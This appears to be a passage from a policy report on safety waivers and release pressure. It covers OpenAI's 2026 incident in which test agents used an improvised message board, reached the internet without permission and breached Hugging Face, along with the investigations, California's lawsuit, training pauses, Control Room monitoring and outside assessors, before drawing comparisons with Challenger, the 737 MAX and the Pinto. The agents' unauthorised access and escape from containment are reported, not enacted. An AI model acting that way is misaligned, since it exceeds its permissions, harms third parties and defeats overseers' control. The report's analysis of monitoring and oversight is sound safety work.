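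OpenAI also had warnings. In May, an internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. According to Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI withdrew that access, but agents continued to get online in May and June. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, describes an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack. Responders traced the suspicious activity to agents using the message board, and on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, but the leaders who dealt with it didn't know about the message board or understand its significance.

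OpenAI wrote that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. It didn't explain what the on-call staff were thinking, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the company's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. The on-call staff may have feared delaying a launch or thought the activity was harmless. Executives had cited the release schedule when employees warned them about poor monitoring, but no public evidence connects that exchange to the decision on 27 June.

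The fault was in the testing conditions, not a skipped release review. The main driver of the attack was a research model that OpenAI used only internally, so there was no launch to approve. Apart from the disputed clause about internal use, OpenAI's framework required safeguards during development only for Critical models, and the company had not yet classified any model as Critical.

The incident also shows that a safety test can itself cause harm, a cost the check-or-skip formula left out. A 1% chance of an escape that does $200 million in damage would add $2 million to the expected cost of the check in the base example, which was worth only $2.88 million. Monitoring that stops 90% of escapes would be worth $1.8 million. A hurried developer that saves money on monitoring can make its safety tests too dangerous to justify.

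### The investigators' findings and California's allegations

OpenAI initially treated the attack mainly as a security problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company later concluded its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on the same day as OpenAI's technical report. For this investigation, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, spent six days at OpenAI.

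METR's report quotes the models' reasoning at length, while OpenAI's includes almost none of it, according to Mowshowitz. OpenAI's report covers decisions going back to May, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Redwood Research's edition of METR's report, covers 26 June to 13 July. It investigates the agents' behaviour, so it is less useful for judging managers.

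The outside researchers also had too much material to read themselves. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it and acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgment than people. The researchers said that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents and thinks these could take weeks or months.

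California went further than either report when it sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the 31-page complaint in San Francisco Superior Court, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). The table compares the state's main allegations with OpenAI's account.

| Subject | OpenAI's account | California's allegation |
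|---|---|---|
| Test environment | It disabled some safeguards to measure the models' true abilities | It knowingly tested dangerous models in a "flawed and exploitable" environment |
| Monitoring | It did not cover all work that involved tools | It tested the models without proper oversight |
| Warning signs | Some could have led to an earlier response | The attack was "entirely foreseeable" |
| Underlying cause | Models used misaligned strategies on hard tasks | OpenAI's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety |

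The two sides agree on much of what happened but disagree about what OpenAI knew beforehand and why it went ahead. Those questions matter most for deciding whether release pressure was to blame. OpenAI can admit that a signal looks important in hindsight without admitting that the attack was foreseeable, because staff may see many alerts that turn out to be harmless. California's argument seems strongest for the alert of 27 June, when responders had already traced the activity to the agents. Its claim about the company's culture needs evidence about motives, which neither investigation set out to collect.

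Bonta also called the attack only one of 80 known incidents. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK notes that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety. Bonta says in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the full extent of the violations is unknown because the company has not been open about them.

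OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from its instructions. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing, so he is right that the problem isn't unique to OpenAI, but that doesn't settle whether OpenAI took enough care. Both disclosures came after the July attack, so they can't show that OpenAI should have expected it.

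California wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that the changes would include monitoring systems and secure test environments. The state also seeks up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two named defendants would together owe up to $400,000, less than the cost of half a day's delay in the base example. A court could count many more violations, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the fine.

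No court had ruled on the claims by 17 November. The suit is about testing and public statements, and is separate from the SB 53 allegations over Astra's missing risk tiers.

### Pauses and withheld releases

OpenAI and Anthropic have both stopped or delayed work for safety reasons, which is the best evidence that developers do not always put launch dates ahead of safety.

| Decision | Timing in 2026 | Length | Reason |
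|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Announced 18 August | Two weeks | The Hugging Face attack and signs that Astra might be Critical |
| OpenAI limits access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities | From launch on 3 September | No fixed end date announced at launch | Astra's Critical classification |
| OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | 11 days | A model in training reached the internet |
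| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported 28 September | Still withheld on 18 November | Results of internal safety tests |
| Anthropic delays initial training of new frontier models | Reported by 1 December | Six weeks | Not prompted by a security incident, according to Anthropic |

OpenAI's first response to the July attack was broader than its two-week pause. It stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then approved work to resume one type at a time, and a significant share was still on hold in mid-August. Its largest planned training run did not resume until 28 August, according to the company's September post *Path to Astra*.

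The September pause followed a smaller incident. The pause lasted 11 days, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (IT之家). Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to the Russian news report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* (The Insider).

GPT-6.1 Astra is the most relevant case because OpenAI withheld the whole model after testing it. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had planned to release it in October but found in internal tests that it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives Astra as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* describes the model as cancelled,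 but OpenAI's wording does not rule out a later release.

This was also a problem with the model's behaviour, like the one OpenAI had discounted in the GPT-4o update. Its 2025 promise to block launches over such problems may have influenced the decision, or the Hugging Face attack may have made its executives more cautious. The decision was probably also easier than it would have been a few months earlier, because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks before and still had a new flagship to sell.

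OpenAI's training pauses in July and September are weaker evidence about release reviews because they were responses to something that had already gone wrong. Astra's limited release, by contrast, shows that a review can change the terms of a launch without preventing it.

In August, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek article that cites TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic later delayed initial training by six weeks. If no incident prompted that delay, it is better evidence of planned caution than OpenAI's emergency pauses are. But it came before there was a model to test, so it can't show whether Anthropic would withhold a finished one.

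Companies also have a reason to publicise their pauses, which make them look responsible, but they can cancel a release before anyone outside knows about it. The public cases therefore show that a bad test result has stopped a launch at least once, but not how often this happens.

The costs are uncertain. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the model activity it covers, although this varies widely by task. At that rate, if running the models in a training programme costs $100 million, monitoring all of it would add about $20 million. OpenAI also said that its security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", without giving a sum, and that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage.

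In its August post, OpenAI didn't name the person or committee that ordered the two-week pause. Under OpenAI's framework, the decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra belonged to leadership, so the executives who can waive a review can also use its results to stop a launch.

### Safety cases before training

On 29 September OpenAI published guidelines for deciding whether a reinforcement-learning run may go ahead. The team must present a safety case covering how it trains the model to behave, contains the model and monitors what the model does. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review the safety case, and that each should have a veto.

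Giving each reviewer a veto is a real change from letting one leader reject the experts' advice. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 40% chance of approving an unsafe run. If they judge independently, the chance that all three approve it falls to 6.4%, though it falls less if they share the same information and deadline. But if each reviewer would also wrongly block 10% of safe runs, together they would block about 27%, and colleagues would soon press them to object less often.

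OpenAI also wants the performance reviews of managers responsible for a run to cover its safety case and their response to any incident. This could counteract the usual reward for finishing on time, provided that managers are penalised for a poor safety case even when nothing goes wrong. Otherwise, because an unsafe run usually ends without an accident, whether they are penalised would depend mostly on luck.

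Under the firmer guidelines, developers should track whether models recognise that they are being tested, with thresholds that can block a run, and should keep unalterable records of agents' actions. OpenAI still describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star", and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not releases or internal use, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

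OpenAI's November policy covers those later stages. It requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff, and another before it reaches customers. At each stage, OpenAI considers whether its combined protections are strong enough for what the model can do and what it has access to. During training, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it knows less about how the model will behave. Once people use the model for real work, OpenAI has to rely more on the model's alignment.

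The reviews before internal use fill part of the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed. But OpenAI says only that its decisions "may" go to the Safety Advisory Group, with oversight by the board's safety committee, so the company can choose which cases the group sees. Requiring every model with High abilities to go to the group before internal use would make it harder for a rushed team to decide that its own case was routine.

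### Rules that stop work automatically

OpenAI now enforces part of this process with software called Control Room, a central system that controls whether research jobs may keep using a model. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job involving agents needs a link to an approved safety case. If monitors or staff decide to stop a job, Control Room blocks further output from the model within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, it denies all requests. A team under pressure would find it harder to skip the paperwork quietly, but the system can't detect a poor safety case that somebody has approved.

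OpenAI also now expects staff to pause an activity if they receive a highest-priority alert about it and can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, the on-call staff could let the evaluation continue after tracing suspicious activity to the agents. Under the new rule, they would probably have had to pause it if the alert had been highest-priority. Because staff don't need to prove that a disaster is coming, a junior employee can more easily interrupt an expensive run.

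Some evidence suggests that the monitoring works. When OpenAI replayed the July incident with its new system, the system alerted the security team about half an hour after the agents left the test environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is a favourable test because the developers knew about the incident when they built the system. The September incident is better evidence. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

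These rules remove some discretion in an emergency. They don't prevent a slower kind of waiver, such as giving testers three days with a model that needs three weeks of testing, and nothing alerts anyone that the test was too short.

### Assessors inside OpenAI

Outside assessors with enough access could notice that. On 12 September Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

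| Assessor | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI chooses which staff it can talk to and may request redactions |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Covers less than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Can't publish results on internal-only models |
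| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The assessors are getting much more access than outside testers usually had. Apollo had three days with Astra before its launch, and will now have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. METR can set its own priorities within the run it studies. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

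Critics object mainly that this isn't what Altman promised. Mowshowitz points out that the assessors have no access to the company's Slack and can talk only to certain staff. He welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall far short of employee-level access. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, argues that an investigation isn't independent if its subject has the final say on much of what the investigators examine. For comparison, Anthropic agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access", with exceptions such as the design of its models, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

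OpenAI has reason to limit outsiders' access because they could leak its designs to competitors, and a company that fears leaks may admit no outsiders. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI describes the safety agreements as a first phase that also supports its commitments under a voluntary White House accord.

OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers who, according to Mowshowitz, were closely involved in METR's work on the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that the company denied firing them for raising concerns. The three dispute OpenAI's account and say it never gave them a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Whoever is right, employees may now be more careful about what they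 tell an assessor.

For understanding waivers, the topics assessors examine matter at least as much as their access. Mowshowitz notes that none of the four assessments examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo could find that a safeguard is weak, but its assessment doesn't cover who shortened a test or why. Transluce may get closer, because it and OpenAI plan a further assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027 that would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

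### The decisions that leadership keeps

The new procedures involve more people in decisions and move many of those decisions to an earlier stage. This could reduce release pressure even if executives keep as much discretion as before. At the start of a training run, the company may not yet have promised anyone a launch date, so an objection is less disruptive and reviewers can still change the plan. But they know less about the finished model then, so an early approval can't replace a review before launch.

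Leadership still makes the final decision at that last review, because the September guidelines let the managers veto only training runs. The head of safety could therefore stop OpenAI from continuing to train a model but could only advise against releasing it, even though the release would expose far more people to it.

Robinson, who blamed OpenAI's culture when he resigned, thinks new rules won't be enough. The GPT-4o update supports him to some extent, because a rule that guarantees somebody hears an objection can't make them take it seriously. Expert testers were part of the process and gave a useful warning, but the people who decided trusted other evidence more.

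OpenAI has also proposed limits that would apply to every developer. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate before a model passes a set level of ability. OpenAI argues that common standards would stop careful developers from losing ground to less careful ones, which is the risk a developer takes by pausing alone. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have.

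It also depends on how developers measure ability. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, together with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its models' scores, but it calculates them with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. If developers measured their own models this way, each would still decide for itself whether it had reached the limit.

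## Evidence from spaceflight, aviation and car safety, and from experiments

Outsiders rarely see the memos and emails behind an AI developer's release decision. In other industries, official accident investigators have obtained such records, sometimes covering many years, and questioned the people who accepted the risk. Their reports describe how waivers work in more detail than anything yet known about an AI company. But the best-documented cases are disasters, so they can't show how often similar waivers do no harm.

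### Six waivers before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters. Each joint had two rubber O-rings to seal it, the second as a backup for the first.

NASA had known about weaknesses in the booster joint's design since 1977, when a test showed that the joint opened under pressure instead of closing. Engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, objected in memos in 1978 and 1979. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found no reply to the memos. In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the backup ring might not work, so the joint no longer met a NASA rule requiring such systems to survive a single failure. NASA waived the rule in March 1983, a week before the next launch. Two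 NASA officials said the waiver was meant to let that mission fly, but the man who signed it denied this.

A second series of waivers, in 1985, looks more like a release decision at an AI company. After an April flight, engineers found that the first ring in one joint had never sealed and that gas had started to eat into the second. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint. By Marshall's written definition, a constraint applied until somebody had fixed the problem or had good reason to think it wouldn't occur on the next flight. Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row, all of which returned safely, and then for Challenger.

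Mulloy had imposed the launch constraint and could also waive it. It was meant to stop launches, but in practice he treated it as a rule about what to discuss before them. He testified that it required him to present the latest data at the pre-launch review and show that the damage was still within past experience.

In December 1985 a Marshall director wanted old problems off the list, and Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, asked NASA to close the problem behind the constraint while Thiokol was still looking for a fix. When the commission asked a Thiokol engineer why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy said he had rejected the request, but staff mistakenly marked the problem as closed five days before the launch. As a result, the records showed no constraint or waiver when Challenger flew.

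The constraint applied to a joint in the booster's nozzle. A different type of joint failed on Challenger, so the waivers didn't directly approve the part that failed. But engineers had used the same kind of analysis for both types. They had calculated that a ring could lose at most 0.09 inches to erosion, and the nozzle ring lost 0.171 inches. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested that this should have made them doubt the analysis for the other joint too.

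### What the launch managers didn't know

NASA reviewed every launch at four levels, starting with the contractors and ending at headquarters. The Presidential Commission found that the managers at the top two levels didn't know about the constraint or its six waivers. In February 1985, an 18-page briefing on O-ring damage included a warning that cold weather made leaks more likely. By the time the briefing reached the top level, it was a one-page chart that listed the risk as acceptable and didn't mention temperature.

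On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the rings had warmed to 53°F, the lowest ring temperature on any previous shuttle flight. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F. In a laboratory test, a ring at 100°F had stayed in contact with the metal as the gap widened. At 75°F it had lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it still hadn't regained contact after ten minutes. NASA's managers challenged the recommendation, and two Thiokol employees recalled one manager saying he was "appalled" by it. Thiokol's managers then conferred in private, where one of them asked the head of engineering to put on his management hat, before recommending the launch. The commission concluded that they had changed their minds to accommodate a major customer.

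NASA already had better evidence about temperature than anyone used that night. The managers looked only at flights with damaged rings and saw no pattern, because damage had occurred in both warm and cold weather. When the commission included the undamaged flights, it found that all four launches at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include the four coldest was about 1 in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence, since the commission could choose the dividing line after seeing the data, but the comparison would still have given the engineers a much stronger argument.

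The launch director testified after the accident that he would not have launched if he had known about the 53°F limit, though he had the benefit of hindsight. Still, the people with the authority to stop the launch never had to decide whether to overrule the engineers, because the disagreement was settled two levels below them.

### Normalization of deviance

When the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decision for her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, she expected to find managers breaking rules but came to think that misconduct was the wrong explanation. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her finding that what she had taken for violations were "actions completely in accordance with NASA rules". NASA's rules allowed waivers, and Mulloy had the authority to grant them. In the terms used earlier for AI developers, the waivers were closer to exemptions than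 to breaches.

Her own explanation was what she called the normalization of deviance, in which people inside an organisation gradually come to accept something that outsiders would find alarming. In NASA's case it worked roughly like this. The designers had expected no erosion. When some appeared, engineers investigated, found a plausible cause and calculated how much material a ring could safely lose. The next flight returned safely, which seemed to confirm the calculation. NASA then compared later damage with the damage it had already accepted, and no longer with the original expectation of none.

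The warnings were also hard to interpret at the time. Vaughan explains in *System Effects* that a flight with damage was often followed by one with little or none, so engineers thought they had fixed the problem. Some incidents were so unusual that nobody expected them to happen again. Others happened so often that they began to seem normal. NASA did stop flights for clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, but it kept to the schedule when problems were ambiguous and the shuttle seemed to be tolerating them.

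This fits the AI evidence quite well. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra when the model did badly in the company's own safety tests. The disputed cases involve vague unease about a sycophantic model, jailbreaks judged "not blocking", and alerts that looked harmless.

The commission blamed managers at Marshall for keeping problems to themselves. Vaughan argues that nearly everyone at NASA knew about the O-ring problem, and that the organisation's structure hid how serious the problem was because each level relied on the analysis of the level below. The launch director's testimony supports the commission, but later events support Vaughan. NASA transferred or retired the managers responsible, opened its reviews to more engineers and began tracking anomalies. The new managers still made much the same mistake with foam, accepting for years that pieces broke off and struck the vehicle, and in 2003 NASA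 lost a second shuttle, Columbia.

One reform that NASA didn't fully carry out was making its safety staff independent. The commission had wanted a central safety office with direct authority over all of the agency's other safety offices. NASA created the central office but let each space centre keep its own safety organisation, funded by the activities it was supposed to oversee.

The theory is easier to apply after an accident than before one, because an organisation that correctly concludes an anomaly is harmless goes through the same steps as one that concludes this wrongly. Both notice the problem, study it, accept it and carry on. The difference is whether anybody understands the cause well enough to predict the next result. At NASA, the damage kept varying from flight to flight in ways that nobody could explain.

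### A thousandfold disagreement about risk

The physicist Richard Feynman, another member of the commission, asked people at NASA and its contractors how likely the shuttle was to fail. He reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that their estimates ranged from about 1 in 100, mostly from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. He pointed out that if management's estimate were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

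He found a similar spread when he asked about the main engines alone.

| Who made the estimate | Chance of engine failure |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| NASA engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The manufacturer's engineers were much more confident than the customer's, so the estimates don't simply divide engineers from managers. The person with the least to gain from a launch gave the most pessimistic estimate. Four estimates can't establish a rule, but they are a reason to ask for at least one from an outsider.

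Past launches also provided a check on the estimates. Louis Ullian, the safety officer for the launch range, had counted nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs and that great care might get the rate slightly below 1 in 100. NASA replied that the rockets Ullian had counted were unmanned and that a manned vehicle was necessarily more reliable. The shuttle program lost two of its 135 missions, or about 1 in 68.

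NASA's managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The 24 successful launches before the Challenger disaster were weak evidence for the managers' figure. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row was almost 100% if the managers were right and 79% if the engineers were, so the record was only about 1.3 times as likely under the managers' figure. The failure that followed was 1,000 times as likely under the engineers' figure.

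A gap this wide can determine whether a developer runs a check. In the earlier example of a 14-day check and a trillion-dollar disaster, the check was worth running if the risk was above about 1 in 54,000. A manager who put the risk at 1 in 100,000 would waive the check, and an engineer who put it at 1 in 100 would think that reckless.

Feynman also showed how people can weaken a numerical rule without repealing it. For the blades in one of the engine's fuel pumps, NASA had started from a rule that two samples must each run without failure for twice the time it wanted to certify. Then some blades cracked after 1,375 seconds at full power, and NASA set the limit at that time, giving up the factor of two. Others argued that only a completely broken blade should count as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. They may have been right that cracks grew slowly enough to catch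 between flights, but they had changed what counted as passing the test after seeing the results.

Officials arrived at a "safety factor of three" for the O-rings in a similar way. On one flight, erosion had reached a third of the depth at which the ring would fail, and they presented this as a margin. Feynman compared it to a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load. The design has failed even though the bridge is still standing, because the beam wasn't supposed to crack at all.

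### Boeing employees who approved Boeing's work

The 737 MAX shows what can happen when a regulator delegates approvals to the company it regulates. Two of these airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS wrongly pushed the nose down because it relied on a single sensor that gave a false reading.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft, but it lets some Boeing employees, known as authorized representatives, do part of the work. Boeing pays them, but they are supposed to represent the FAA's interests. The arrangement makes sense because Boeing's engineers know the aircraft better than a regulator could and the FAA can't examine every part itself. A delegated approval threshold at an AI company has the same rationale.

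The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a survey that Boeing ran among these employees in November 2016, at the busiest stage of the MAX's certification. The survey, which the committee got from a whistleblower, produced several findings about undue influence. The FAA investigated much later. According to Claims Journal (2020), in June 2019 and March 2020, after both crashes, it sent Boeing letters about possible pressure on these employees.

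Business Jet Traveler reports that in at least one case, in 2016, a representative raised a concern inside Boeing but didn't pass it on to the FAA, and Boeing didn't change the design enough to address it. An employee in that position has to decide whether to raise an objection with the employer or the regulator, and the employer controls their career. Even when the FAA's own experts objected, the agency's managers sometimes overruled them "at the behest of Boeing", in the committee's words, quoted in Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020).

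Boeing also did not tell the FAA or the airlines about an adverse test result, and no rule required it to. The FAA assumed in its guidelines that pilots would respond to a fault of this kind within four seconds. One of Boeing's test pilots had taken about ten seconds in a test, and Boeing recorded the outcome as catastrophic.

Part of the problem was that Boeing and the FAA classified the MAX as a derivative of the 737, the twelfth since the FAA first certified that aircraft in 1967. The MAX therefore needed only an amended certificate, and the review concentrated on what had changed and the areas those changes affected. The House Transportation Committee thought this had encouraged Boeing's engineers to treat MCAS as a small addition and to neglect how it might interact with the pilots and other systems. An AI developer does something similar when it describes a new model as an update.

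Accounts differ on whether a full review would have caught the fault. A special committee set up by the Department of Transportation asked a range of experts, and all of them said that certifying the MAX as a new aircraft would not have made it safer. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called that conclusion "utterly incorrect", because a new aircraft would have had to meet safety rules written since 1967. The experts may be right about how much attention the FAA would have paid, but the engineer has the better argument about crew alerts, since the MAX lacked some modern warning systems because the older rules applied.

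The evidence on production pressure is weaker than it first appears. Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory, warned Boeing's leaders in summer 2018 that exhausted staff were making mistakes, and advised them to pause production. Boeing's chief executive later confirmed that the company had not reduced the production rate. But the committee found no evidence that the factory's problems contributed to either crash. Boeing had also halted the MAX's test flights in May 2017 over possibly defective engine parts, although it delivered the first MAX to an airline less than a week later.

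Democratic staff wrote the report, which harshly criticises both Boeing and the FAA. Both later suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. If it did, the case is more worrying for AI, because California's law mostly requires developers to follow rules they wrote themselves.

### Ford's memo on fuel leaks

In a 1973 memo, Ford estimated that making cars and light trucks leak less fuel when they rolled over would cost about $137 million, or $11 a vehicle for 12.5 million vehicles. It estimated that the change would prevent 180 deaths from burns, 180 serious burn injuries and the loss of 2,100 vehicles. Ford valued these at $200,000, $67,000 and $700 each, for a total benefit of $49.5 million, which was less than the cost.

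The memo is poor evidence of how Ford decided what to do about the Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture when another car hit it from behind. The legal scholar Gary Schwartz explained in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that Ford wrote the memo for the federal safety regulator, which was considering a new standard. The memo covered vehicles in general and concerned rollovers, not rear-end collisions. It nevertheless became famous as supposed proof that Ford had knowingly let people burn in the Pinto.

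The Ford memo still shows what a cost-benefit table can hide. Its result depended heavily on the value assigned to a life, which came from the regulator. The benefit of the fix would have equaled its cost if that value had been about $690,000 and everything else had stayed the same. The memo also left out lawsuits, lost sales and damage to Ford's reputation. That makes some sense in an estimate of costs to society, but a company that used the same table for its own decision would have missed some of its largest losses. The version of the ALARP rule used earlier excuses a company only when the cost is more than three times the benefit. Here it was 2.8 times, so Ford would have had to make the change under that rule.

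Schwartz's correction is also a reason to interpret leaked documents from AI companies cautiously. If a spreadsheet compares the cost of a safety test with expected harm, readers can't tell from the numbers alone whether it was the reason for a waiver, a reply to a regulator or an exercise that nobody acted on.

### Near misses in the laboratory

NASA's managers became more confident each time a damaged shuttle came home. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested whether people in general react this way. In one task, participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and chose whether to drive on or wait when a storm might be coming. Those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged were more likely to drive on, although everyone had the same information about the odds of damage.

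The researchers' explanation is that a lucky escape makes a risk feel less dangerous without changing people's estimate of its probability. If so, showing a manager the correct figure may not help much. The manager may accept that the risk is 2% and still feel no need to worry, because nothing went wrong last time.

In another of their studies, participants judged a manager whose space mission had narrowly escaped disaster through luck. They rated this manager almost as highly as one whose mission had gone well, and much more highly than one who had made the same decisions and failed. A company that promotes people on results will tend to reward those who waived a check and avoided harm by luck.

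Later work by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin (2012), much of it about hurricanes, found that the effect can reverse. People became less careful when they thought of a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen, but more careful when their attention was drawn to how nearly it had happened. This suggests that AI developers can make readers of an incident log more likely to act by recording how close each incident came to causing harm. For example, a log could describe the agents' unauthorised internet access at OpenAI in May 2026 as "agents got out and could have attacked someone" rather than "no harm done".

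Participants in these experiments made hypothetical choices, with no career or product launch at risk. The results are good evidence that the bias exists, but they only weakly indicate how large it is in a company.

### Deadlines and rivals

Time pressure has had mixed effects on risk-taking in experiments. In *Tempus Fugit* (2013), Martin Kocher, Julius Pahlke and Stefan Trautmann had people choose between gambles with or without a tight time limit. The time limit made little difference when people could only gain, and made them more cautious when they could only lose. When they could either gain or lose, the effect depended on how the researchers presented the choice.

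This does not show that deadlines make AI developers more careful, because the participants had seconds to choose between known odds. An executive with a launch on Friday has plenty of time to think, but the deadline gives the executive more to lose by delaying. It also leaves testers too few days to find out what the odds are, an effect that no gambling task captures.

Experiments modelled directly on an AI race are more relevant, but few exist. In the study by Fernández Domingos and Han, volunteers seemed to respond more to a rival's unsafe move than to the danger of a setback. Thiokol's managers may have felt similar pressure from competitors, who they knew wanted the booster contract. One of the company's engineers had warned in July 1985 that NASA might give the contract to another company.

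### Where the comparison with AI holds

Some of these mechanisms depend only on how an organisation divides authority, so they should apply to AI developers with little change. The clearest example is a waiver that the person responsible for the schedule can grant without telling anyone more senior. The commission found that NASA had no system that made every level of management consider launch constraints and their waivers. Most AI developers don't appear to have one either, though it would be easy to create. Each waiver could go automatically to the board and expire after one release, so that each renewal would need a new argument.

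Information also gets lost inside AI companies, much as it did at NASA. For example, the OpenAI leaders who dealt with the July 2026 outage didn't know about the agents' message board, which other staff had already seen.

The problems with delegated safety review also apply to AI developers, which have weaker safeguards. Boeing's representatives at least had a duty to an outside regulator that could ground the aircraft. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is appointed by the leadership it advises, and Meta's automated reviews rely on what the product team reports. Robinson asks AI companies to work more like airports and nuclear plants, but the 737 MAX shows that layers of protection help only if the people in them can object without putting their own positions at risk.

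Other parts of the comparison are only suggestive. One shuttle flight was a fairly good guide to the next because the boosters were nearly identical. A new AI model can differ from its predecessor in ways that nobody has measured, so a clean record should count for even less. NASA took almost six months to fly its six missions under waiver, while a developer that updates a model every week could release six updates under waiver in six weeks. That speed might make bad habits form faster, but it might also reveal small failures sooner. A developer can also withdraw a hosted model after a bad result, which NASA couldn't do with a shuttle already in flight.

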